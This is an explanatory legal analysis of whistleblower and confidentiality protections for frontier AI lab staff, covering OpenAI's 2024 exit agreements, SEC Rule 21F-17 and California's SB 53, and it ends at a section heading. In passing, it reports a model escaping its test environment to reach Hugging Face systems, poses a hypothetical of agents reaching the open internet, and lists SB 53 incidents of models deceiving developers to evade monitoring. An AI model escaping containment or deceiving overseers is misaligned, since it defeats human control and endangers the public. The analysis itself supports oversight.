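# Whistleblower and Confidentiality Law for AI Lab Staff Who Raise Safety Concerns: Gaps Between Jurisdictions

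## What whistleblower and confidentiality laws protect, and four warnings to test them

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Confidentiality law, through contracts and trade secret law, lets a company stop its workers from sharing what they learn at work. Both apply to the staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether an employee can report a safety problem and keep their job depends on how these laws interact, which varies between countries and between US states.

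### Why staff see what outsiders cannot

A frontier developer does much of its work with a model before anyone outside the company can use it, and some models are never released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares a publicly sold model with one that a company runs only for its own work. Users complain about the public model, and researchers and journalists examine it, but the internal model leaves no such evidence. Regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what those systems can do, or whether the company follows its own safety procedures. At US nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. Internal versions of models also tend to run with fewer safeguards. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request.

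The gap may well widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small and the forecast may prove wrong, but the problem already exists.

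Company reports can fill part of the gap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers should disclose about their internal models, partly through the private reports that new AI laws require. But the company writes those reports, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way of checking them under the new California and New York laws. If a report is wrong, the people who ran the tests are the most likely to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among the tools of risk governance for a similar reason, which is that much AI development happens out of public view.

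The same is true in other industries. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation, and its recommendation to member states, *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014), says that some European whistleblower laws followed disasters in which staff had known of the problem but either kept quiet or spoke up without effect. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites figures from other industries that attribute the discovery of 40% of fraud to whistleblowers and 16.5% to internal audits. Fraud is an imperfect comparison because it usually leaves a money trail and a victim. A dangerous model may leave neither until something goes wrong, so insiders may matter even more in AI.

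### The parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law protects workers from punishment by their employer for only one kind of report, the *protected disclosure*. Such punishment is called *retaliation* and means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or other harm inflicted because of the disclosure. The law does not make the reported conduct illegal, and it may not oblige anyone to act on the report. Companies sometimes make similar promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's, which offers staff who raise concerns about its safety framework protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity. But a company's promise protects workers only as far as they can enforce it, and a statute is supposed to give them the means to do so.

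Some whistleblower laws protect only employees. At AI companies, this leaves out the contractors, outside firms and unpaid academics who do a good deal of the safety testing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that outside testers depend on access that the company can withdraw when a tester finds something inconvenient. The Council of Europe would cover everyone who works for an organisation, paid or not, and people who have since left. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, notes that wider coverage may require developers to build extra reporting channels for contractors and third parties.

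A law also has to define what workers may report. Some statutes list categories, such as crimes or dangers to health, and others use a general phrase like "harm to the public interest". Terracol (2018), in *A Best Practice Guide for Whistleblowing Legislation*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, warns against closed lists but concedes that the general phrase is open to interpretation. People who are not sure that their concern qualifies tend to stay silent. Safety testers face a further risk because finding problems is their job, so an employer can argue that a tester's report was ordinary work, not whistleblowing. Lawyers call such a report *duty speech*, and Ganz and Koch find that US states do not protect it consistently.

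Protection also depends on who receives the warning. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three recipients: the employer, a government body, and the public, usually through the press. Protection tends to be weakest for workers who go to the press. According to research cited by the Council of Europe, most whistleblowers go to their employer first whatever the law requires, so the dispute is about what should happen when that fails. Terracol opposes any rule that makes it harder to approach a regulator than a manager. The Council of Europe would let a court consider whether a worker went public without trying the company's own system. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI worker knew of no government channel and assumed that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. Another thought that an anonymous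 tip to a journalist might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but would prefer a proper channel if there were one.

Whistleblower laws usually require a worker to have a *reasonable belief* in the danger they report, rather than certainty. Ganz and Koch define this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. Under the Council of Europe's version, workers stay protected even if they are mistaken or the threat never materialises. Some statutes use "good faith" instead, but Terracol advises against that wording because it invites a test of the worker's motives. In an AI lab, the reference to expertise in Ganz and Koch's definition could help or hurt the worker. An experienced evaluator may reasonably see danger in a test result that means nothing to a judge, but an employer can also argue that an expert should have recognised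 the mistake.

Last comes the remedy. A worker who proves retaliation can typically get the job back, or back pay and damages. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives some idea of how cases end. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal statutes, counted 891 outcomes in the worker's favour in fiscal year 2023. Only 23 were findings that the employer had probably retaliated; the other 868 were settlements. (These are counts of successes, so they say nothing about the odds of winning.)

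Much of the difficulty lies in proving retaliation, because the employer knows why it dismissed someone and the worker has to infer it. Ganz and Koch favour a two-step rule. The worker shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Delay adds to the difficulty. Wilson and colleagues describe an OSHA investigation, prompted by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, that took nearly four years. AI staff have more than a salary to lose in the meantime. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. Many AI staff across the industry also need an employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States.

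### A broken law or a danger

The design choice that most affects AI safety warnings is what the worker may report. *Violation-based protection* applies only if the worker reasonably believes that someone has broken a law or rule or, in some systems, may break one. *Danger-based protection* applies if the worker reasonably believes that a serious danger exists, even if no law forbids it.

In a heavily regulated industry, the distinction may hardly matter. A mechanic who finds a cracked part on an airliner can probably cite a safety regulation as well as the crack. Frontier AI has far fewer regulations, as 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, use the file-sharing service Napster to show how long the law can take to catch up. When Napster started in 1999, nobody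 could be sure whether it was legal. By the time courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle whether those were legal until 2005.

Bullock and Arnold then imagine an AI company whose own tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. This may be illegal, because after a disaster a determined prosecutor might make some broad criminal statute fit. But the employee has to decide whether to report before the disaster, and under violation-based protection that means risking a career on a legal question that specialists could not answer with confidence. Under danger-based protection, the employee has to judge whether the model is dangerous, which they are much better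 placed to do.

It has a weakness of its own, though. A common wording in US law requires a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree about how risky powerful AI is. One proposal it cites would require only a reasonable belief that the disclosure makes a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues reply that US federal employees have had the "substantial and specific" standard for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

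Both sides may be right, but about different warnings. A tester with a bad evaluation result has something specific to report, while a researcher who fears on general grounds that the next generation of models will escape human control may not. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law with this wording would probably leave "highly speculative" fears unprotected. Legislators can also set a much higher threshold. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the danger has to be catastrophic.

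Another proposal, from Wilson and colleagues, is to protect workers who report that a company has broken its public safety commitments. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected when a draft of the California report seemed to protect workers only if they reported a breach of company policy, because this would give companies a reason to adopt weak policies or none. The objection is convincing where a broken promise is the only ground on which a worker can report a danger that breaks no law. It has less force against Wilson and colleagues, who would add broken promises to a list that already includes illegality and risk to the public, so workers could still make protected reports about a company with no policies.

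### What confidentiality law protects

A *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract that forbids a worker from sharing the employer's confidential information. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. A *trade secret* is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Information can qualify without a special contract. In the United States, a worker who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges.

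Some of these limits are justified. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes what could happen if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model. A company could hire a rival's employee to obtain the rival's algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and developers would have less reason to invest in research. Disclosure can also endanger the public, since publishing exactly how a model helps with a weapon gives that information to people who want the weapon. Non-disparagement agreements are harder to justify, because they protect a company's reputation, and banning criticism based on public facts doesn't protect any secrets.

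Most of the specialists GAO interviewed, from organisations that advise whistleblowers and employers, said that sweeping or unclear NDAs deter reports even when no court would enforce them, because workers do not know they are unenforceable. Legal advice would help, but it costs money. This evidence rests on the judgement of experienced advisers, since a count of people who stayed silent would be very hard to make. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff with confidentiality agreements may also hold back from outside reviewers whom the company has let in to check whether it follows its own safety rules.

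The conflict between reporting and confidentiality is narrower than it first appears. A confidential report to a government office does not reveal anything to a competitor. Wilson and colleagues also argue that the result of a safety test, such as a finding of serious risk, may not be a trade secret even where the testing method is. The Council of Europe says an employer should not be able to use a worker's contract to block or punish a public-interest report. National laws often provide less protection. US federal trade secret law, for example, exempts confidential reports to officials only when they concern a suspected violation of law, so a worker who reports a lawful danger may not be covered by this exemption either.

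### Four test warnings

Four fictional warnings make it easier to compare countries' laws. Each comes from an employee who has signed an ordinary NDA, reasonably believes the warning, and is dismissed soon after giving it.

1. In the *explosives warning*, a safety tester finds that a model gives strong help with attacks using conventional explosives, and the company releases it anyway. The tester reports the results in confidence to a government agency responsible for public safety.
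2. In the *cut-testing warning*, an evaluation engineer learns that managers have cut safety testing short, against a promise that they made inside the company and never published. The engineer complains to a senior executive.
3. In the *open-internet warning*, a red-teamer, whose job is to attack the company's systems in search of weaknesses, sees that AI agents under test keep reaching the open internet. They have done no harm so far. The red-teamer puts this in a routine report to a manager.
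4. In the *broken-framework warning*, a compliance officer finds that the company does not do what its published safety framework says about testing for severe risks and controlling them. The officer tells the regulator responsible for AI companies or, where there is none, the nearest public authority.

The first three warnings appear to describe lawful conduct. The explosives warning adapts an example from the Institute for Law & AI, which chose it because a law written around a short list of catastrophes, such as biological weapons or loss of control, can miss a model that helps terrorists with ordinary bombs. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety protocol without violating any existing law. In the cut-testing warning, the public also never heard the company's promise.

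The open-internet warning resembles a real case. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had reported the risk to the government beforehand. In the fictional case, no break-in has happened yet, and the report has not left the company.

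Of the four warnings, only the one about a broken framework can readily be presented as a report of lawbreaking, and only because of recent changes. In 2024, as Wilson and colleagues recount, OpenAI staff who wanted to complain about unmet safety commitments had to argue that the company had misled its investors. Since then, according to Kwon and Casper's chronology, the EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York enacted its RAISE Act in December. A report that described only a broken promise in 2024 might therefore have described a breach of law at the same company two years later, depending on where the compliance officer worked. The legal status of the other three warnings can change too. A new rule on testing or containment could make the reported conduct illegal, and a move to a jurisdiction that protects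 reports of danger could mean that the conduct no longer has to be illegal for the warning to be protected.

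## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The first big public dispute over how far an AI company could silence its staff began with the exit agreements OpenAI gave departing employees. The Institute for Law & AI says news of these agreements first drew serious attention from lawmakers and the press to AI whistleblowing.

### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, which *vests*, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. Technology workers generally think of vested equity as already theirs, like salary in the bank, but under OpenAI's corporate documents, departing employees had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their vested units (OpenAI's equivalent of shares). A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, so someone who read that clause on joining had little reason to worry. The document OpenAI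 gave departing employees was much longer and included a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) and a non-disparagement agreement. According to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the blogger Willison on May 17, 2024, it banned them from criticizing OpenAI for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it.

OpenAI also gave people little time to sign, and in at least two cases the offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, the company reminded them that not signing could affect their equity. After another refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, the company changed its threat, writing that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. These are occasional sales that a private company organises so that staff can turn shares into cash. Because the shares have no public market, people excluded from these sales would still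 own their shares but might have no way to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. Time reports that he risked about $2 million in equity. Gantt, a Harvard law student who writes on labour law, gives about $1.7 million, which looks more precise. Neither figure can be exact, since Kokotajlo himself wrote that he was unsure how to value the units, which he said were probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, although he did not yet know what he would say. He was still not free to share the company's secrets, because he had accepted a duty of confidentiality when he was hired.

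Piper's report appeared on May 17. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers that let the company cancel equity, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that contained the 60-day threat. Kwon told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it only about a month earlier. Departing staff had faced the threat whether or not the executives remembered it, and the signatures alone do not prove that either man had read the terms.

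Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI wrote to its former staff on May 23 and promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. The promise therefore covered Kokotajlo too. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former staff from it, except those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

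The release left confidentiality duties in place. One former employee noticed that it did not clearly lift the ban on mentioning the agreement, and asked the company for permission before saying publicly that the agreement existed. On tender offers, OpenAI said only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

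### The letter of June 2024

Less than two weeks later, 13 current and former AI company staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

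It asked AI companies to commit themselves to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
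4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The first principle would have ruled out the exit agreements, and its wording also covers the tender-offer threat, which interferes with vested equity without cancelling it. The fourth goes furthest, because it would protect people who make company secrets public. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should use an adequate anonymous channel first once one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go to the public. The letter does not say who would judge whether a channel is adequate or has failed, and a company and a worried employee are likely to disagree about that.

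The "Right to Warn" letter justifies these commitments on the grounds that AI companies know far more about their systems' dangers than anyone else and have only weak duties to share that information. Current and former staff are among the few people who could fill the gap, but broad confidentiality agreements leave them able to complain only to the company that may be ignoring the problem. The signatories called whistleblower law insufficient because it deals mainly with lawbreaking, and no regulation yet covers many of the dangers that worried them. They instead proposed voluntary promises, which companies could adopt at once but could also drop.

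### The complaint to the SEC

In the same month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers took OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Unlike any AI regulator, the SEC had a rule against contracts that keep people from talking to it. On July 1 the whistleblowers followed up with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, they wanted the agency to enforce its rules on such agreements swiftly and aggressively. A German news report, heise's *OpenAI*, adds that they asked for penalties and for the SEC to inform employees of their rights. OpenAI replied that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

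Senator Charles Grassley obtained the letter and put questions to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked to see the revised agreements and asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. He also asked how often staff had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had given it. Requiring permission would itself be a serious obstacle, because an employee who must ask the employer before approaching a regulator can no longer do so anonymously.

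No outcome of the complaint appears to have become public. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation.

SEC Rule 21F-17, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against that person. The rule has an exception for what lawyers learn while representing clients. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff may also talk to them without the consent of the company's lawyers.

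The SEC has read the rule broadly. *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, from Kohn's law firm KKC, reports that the engineering contractor KBR paid the first penalty, $130,000. KKC brought the case that led to it. Mondaq describes a later settlement that looks more like the OpenAI dispute. The employer gave separation pay only to people who signed a statement that they had not filed a complaint with any federal agency, and the SEC treated the request for that statement as a breach. OpenAI's departing employees had more to lose, because the company made them sign to keep equity they had already earned. Being privately held would not have protected OpenAI, because the SEC has fined several private companies under the rule, according to ACC, an association of in-house lawyers.

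Settlements show how the SEC interprets the rule, but a court might not accept that interpretation. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, questions whether the agency had the power to adopt the rule. So far the courts seem to favour the SEC. Allen Matkins' *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority* cites a federal decision in New York that rejected such a challenge. In a 2021 case that Proskauer summarises, a court in the same district found that an online auction company broke the rule by making investors sign agreements not to talk to the SEC and then trying to enforce them.

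For AI staff, the main problem is that the rule protects only conversations with one agency about one body of law. To use it, a tester has to present a safety concern as a claim that the company misled investors, and the NDA still applies if the tester approaches any other agency or a journalist.

### When a court will enforce a promise of silence

Outside securities law, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, US courts usually let competent adults sign away whatever rights they choose, unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Courts sometimes use that exception to refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower.

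The public policy exception is easiest to apply when a worker reports a crime to the authorities, because the legislature has already declared the conduct wrong and a private contract should not help hide it. When the conduct is dangerous but legal, a judge has to find another source for the public policy. Public safety is an obvious candidate, but the employer can respond that the legislature could have banned the conduct and has not.

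The same idea supports a separate claim for wrongful dismissal when an employer fires someone for a reason that violates clearly established public policy. Gantt thinks an employee fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might win such a claim. The Institute for Law & AI is more cautious, noting that the doctrine varies by state and that even lawyers often cannot predict whether it will cover a particular report.

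OpenAI's retreat did not resolve the legal uncertainty. Bullock and Arnold point out that another frontier developer could still offer its staff the same contract. Legislators can remove the uncertainty by declaring that workers cannot waive their whistleblower rights by contract, as the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do.

### The trade secret immunity and the explosives warning

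Even if a court refuses to enforce the NDA, the employer may still sue under trade secret law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers an immunity, which employers' lawyers have disliked from early on. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) calls the immunity a serious risk for companies.

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets two main conditions for the immunity. The worker must disclose the secret in confidence to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official, and must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A worker who meets both conditions is immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law.

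Workers may also include a trade secret in a court filing if they file it under seal. A worker who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can share the secret with their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. The U.S. Code also requires employers to mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets. An AI worker's NDA should therefore include some notice of it, although a short notice in a long contract may not reassure anyone.

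The immunity may not cover the tester's explosives warning. The report meets the first condition because it goes in confidence only to a government official. The second condition requires a suspected violation of law, so the report fails it if no law forbids the company to release the model, even though the tester suspects a danger.

The ways around this are narrow. The tester only has to suspect a violation, and a lawyer might find some broad statute that the company could have broken. But if the tester's real purpose was to prevent a bombing, the employer can point to the word "solely" and argue that the legal theory came later. The tester could instead report only the conclusion, which may not be a trade secret. An agency would then have little to check, because the prompts and test methods that would prove the conclusion are the material most likely to qualify as secret.

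The tester's other defences are also weak. Rule 21F-17 does not apply to a report about explosives to an agency other than the SEC. The immunity, as worded, covers liability under trade secret law, so the company could still sue the tester for breaking the NDA, and could still dismiss the tester. The tester would therefore have to rely on the public-policy exception, which is uncertain.

The compliance officer in the broken-framework warning is in a stronger position where a statute requires the company to follow its published framework, because the officer can then honestly report a suspected violation. Confidentiality is barely an issue in the cut-testing and open-internet warnings, because both stay inside the company and neither employee shares a secret with an outsider.

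### Why equity makes these contracts so powerful

Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing workers could lose equity they already owned, whereas an NDA exposes them to a possible lawsuit. The sums in this industry are unusually large. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000.

Anthropic's figures are higher still. When the company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its staff held about $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million each on average, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Early hires raise that average considerably. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, which would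 put the typical holding much nearer to $10 million than to $44 million. Few people would risk even $10 million on a disputed point of contract law.

A company can use unvested equity to put pressure on employees without any special contract, because they usually lose it when their job ends. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so he was giving a general warning about the race to build AI, not reporting misconduct. But an employee with something specific to report has to consider when their shares vest. An employer that wants to punish someone can also dismiss them just before a vesting date, which costs the worker far more than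 a dismissal just after it.

Vested shares in a private company can also constrain people. Andrew Ho told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. Tender offers let staff sell earlier, and *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff have cashed out at US$14 billion. But if the company can choose who takes part, a former employee has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. A stock market listing reduces this leverage. Fore reports that Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings.

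Existing remedies only partly replace lost equity. A worker who proves unlawful retaliation can usually claim compensation for the harm it caused. That could include lost shares, which the court would have to value. Anthropic's shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, so the time chosen for the valuation could alone change a claim by millions of dollars. Private shares are harder to value because they have no daily price. Someone who resigns, as Coxon did, may have no retaliation claim. A worker who signs and stays silent gets no remedy, although silence is the most likely result of a contract like OpenAI's.

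Penalties under Rule 21F-17 are not designed to compensate the worker, and they can be small compared with the equity at stake. KBR's $130,000 penalty is less than a tenth of one year's average stock pay at OpenAI. The SEC also runs a separate programme that rewards whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion paid to over 444 people since 2012, or about $5 million each on average, though a few very large awards probably account for much of the total. An award of that size could make up for the loss of Kokotajlo's units, but the programme rewards information about breaches of securities law, which the tester in the explosives warning does not have.

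### The case for secrecy

AI companies do have information to protect, since rivals could poach staff to obtain algorithms or model weights, and published details of a dangerous capability could help attackers. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger whistleblower protection, accept that a badly drafted law could let disgruntled staff steal from an employer with impunity. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors allege a former engineer hid a recorder in an executive meeting room to capture confidential talk about OpenAI's technology. Riley's *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cited confidentiality when it dismissed the three researchers in 2026.

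None of this justifies punishing a confidential report to the government, which reveals nothing to competitors and can be substantiated without the model weights. Dangerous technical details also do less harm in an agency's files than on a website, if the agency can keep them secure. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends a designated office that already has experience handling sensitive AI information. It adds that companies would have less to fear if the law protected only reports made through that office.

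That last suggestion would leave staff with nowhere else to go if the office ignored them. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted to keep publication as a last resort for this reason. The companies' objection is much stronger against publication, since a published secret reaches competitors and would-be attackers, and nobody can take it back. But the letter offered companies a way to reduce that risk, because the signatories agreed that staff should try an anonymous channel to regulators and independent experts before going to the public, if companies provided one that worked.

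## California: the general whistleblower statute and SB 53

Several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California, where statutes give their staff firmer protection than a judge's view of public policy. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report a breach of law. SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI, added a narrower protection for some AI employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if it breaks no law.

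### The general statute

Under section 1102.5, an employer may not punish an employee for reporting information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee may report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. Employees may also give evidence to a public body holding an inquiry, but the section does not list journalists among the permitted recipients.

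The statute applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so an employer cannot dismiss a tester's report as merely part of the job. It also protects people who refuse to take part in unlawful conduct, and people whom an employer punishes because it suspects they have made a report or may make one.

Contractors have much less protection because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, the statute covers only employees. Some contractors may still qualify, since the statute's definition of an employer includes a "client employer", California's term for a business that gets workers through a labour supplier. The Institute also thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could try to persuade a court that they are really an employee. A self-employed specialist who tests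 models for several labs has little protection.

Section 1102.5 also exempts an employer's trade secret rules and action against employees who break them. A company could therefore claim that it dismissed an employee for disclosing trade secrets in a report, not for making the report.

The main limit for AI staff is that the general statute protects only reports of suspected lawbreaking. An employee can be wrong about the law and still be protected, but a breach of a company's own safety policy does not count by itself, because the policy is not a statute or regulation. Bullock and Arnold told the governor's AI working group in April 2025 that another statute protecting reports of lawbreaking would probably be redundant in California, and that a new law should go further, for example by protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

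### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 added protection for reports of danger, but only for some employees of some companies. Its whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, took effect in January 2026 and binds frontier developers. *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

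In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The list has probably grown since then, because a developer's computing total includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run.

Within these companies, the chapter protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute lists four such incidents:

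1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property loss.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

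It is not yet clear how many people this definition covers. On the Institute for Law & AI's broad reading, it could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the weights. On a narrow reading, it might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. On either reading, coverage depends on the employee's job rather than their knowledge. An engineer who builds training software and happens to see an alarming result may therefore have no right to report the danger, while a safety tester who sees the same result does.

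### The two kinds of protected report

The version of section 1107.1 on FindLaw protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial" danger to public health or safety stemming from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That Act is the part of SB 53 that sets out companies' safety and reporting duties.

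The first is danger-based protection, but the definition of catastrophic risk makes it hard to use. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (Some commentary gives a threshold of 100 people, which comes from an earlier draft.) And section 1107, also on FindLaw, requires the model to do one of three things in that incident:

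- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These pathways exclude some very large dangers. If a criminal directs a model to attack hospital networks, the second pathway does not apply, because a human is in charge of the attack. The Institute also notes that, because of the words "single incident", a model that threatened hundreds of people through separate events at different times might never meet the threshold. The definition also excludes information that is available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to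 the harm.

A fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property either, so a crash in the company's share price cannot contribute to the $1 billion. This clause only governs what counts as property damage or loss in the chapter. It does not limit what a dismissed employee can claim for lost shares, although the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that investigated how the bill changed, took it to mean that a whistleblower could not sue over lost stock value.

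SB 53 lets covered employees report risks before any harm has happened, although the same investigation reported that staff could raise only the four critical safety incidents, three of which require harm to have happened already. The enacted text uses the list of incidents to decide who is a covered employee. A separate clause sets out what that employee may report, and it covers "foreseeable" risks. A tester who reasonably believes that an unreleased model could help someone make a nerve agent that would kill hundreds does not have to wait for a death before reporting the risk.

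The tester still has to judge how large the possible harm is, and few evaluations measure that. A test may show that a model answers questions about a pathogen correctly, but estimating how many people an attacker could then kill requires assumptions about the attacker's skill, equipment and luck. The Institute worries that this will deter people from reporting, and calls the threshold of more than 50 people unprecedented.

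Unlike the general statute, section 1107.1 has no exception for trade secrets, which helps covered employees even when they report a violation that section 1102.5 would also cover. It also omits the general statute's words about job duties. An employer might argue that this omission leaves routine reports unprotected, but the argument looks weak because covered employees are by definition people whose job is to deal with these risks. Excluding what they report at work would leave the chapter with very little to protect. The legislature also told courts to read the act liberally.

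### Where the report may go

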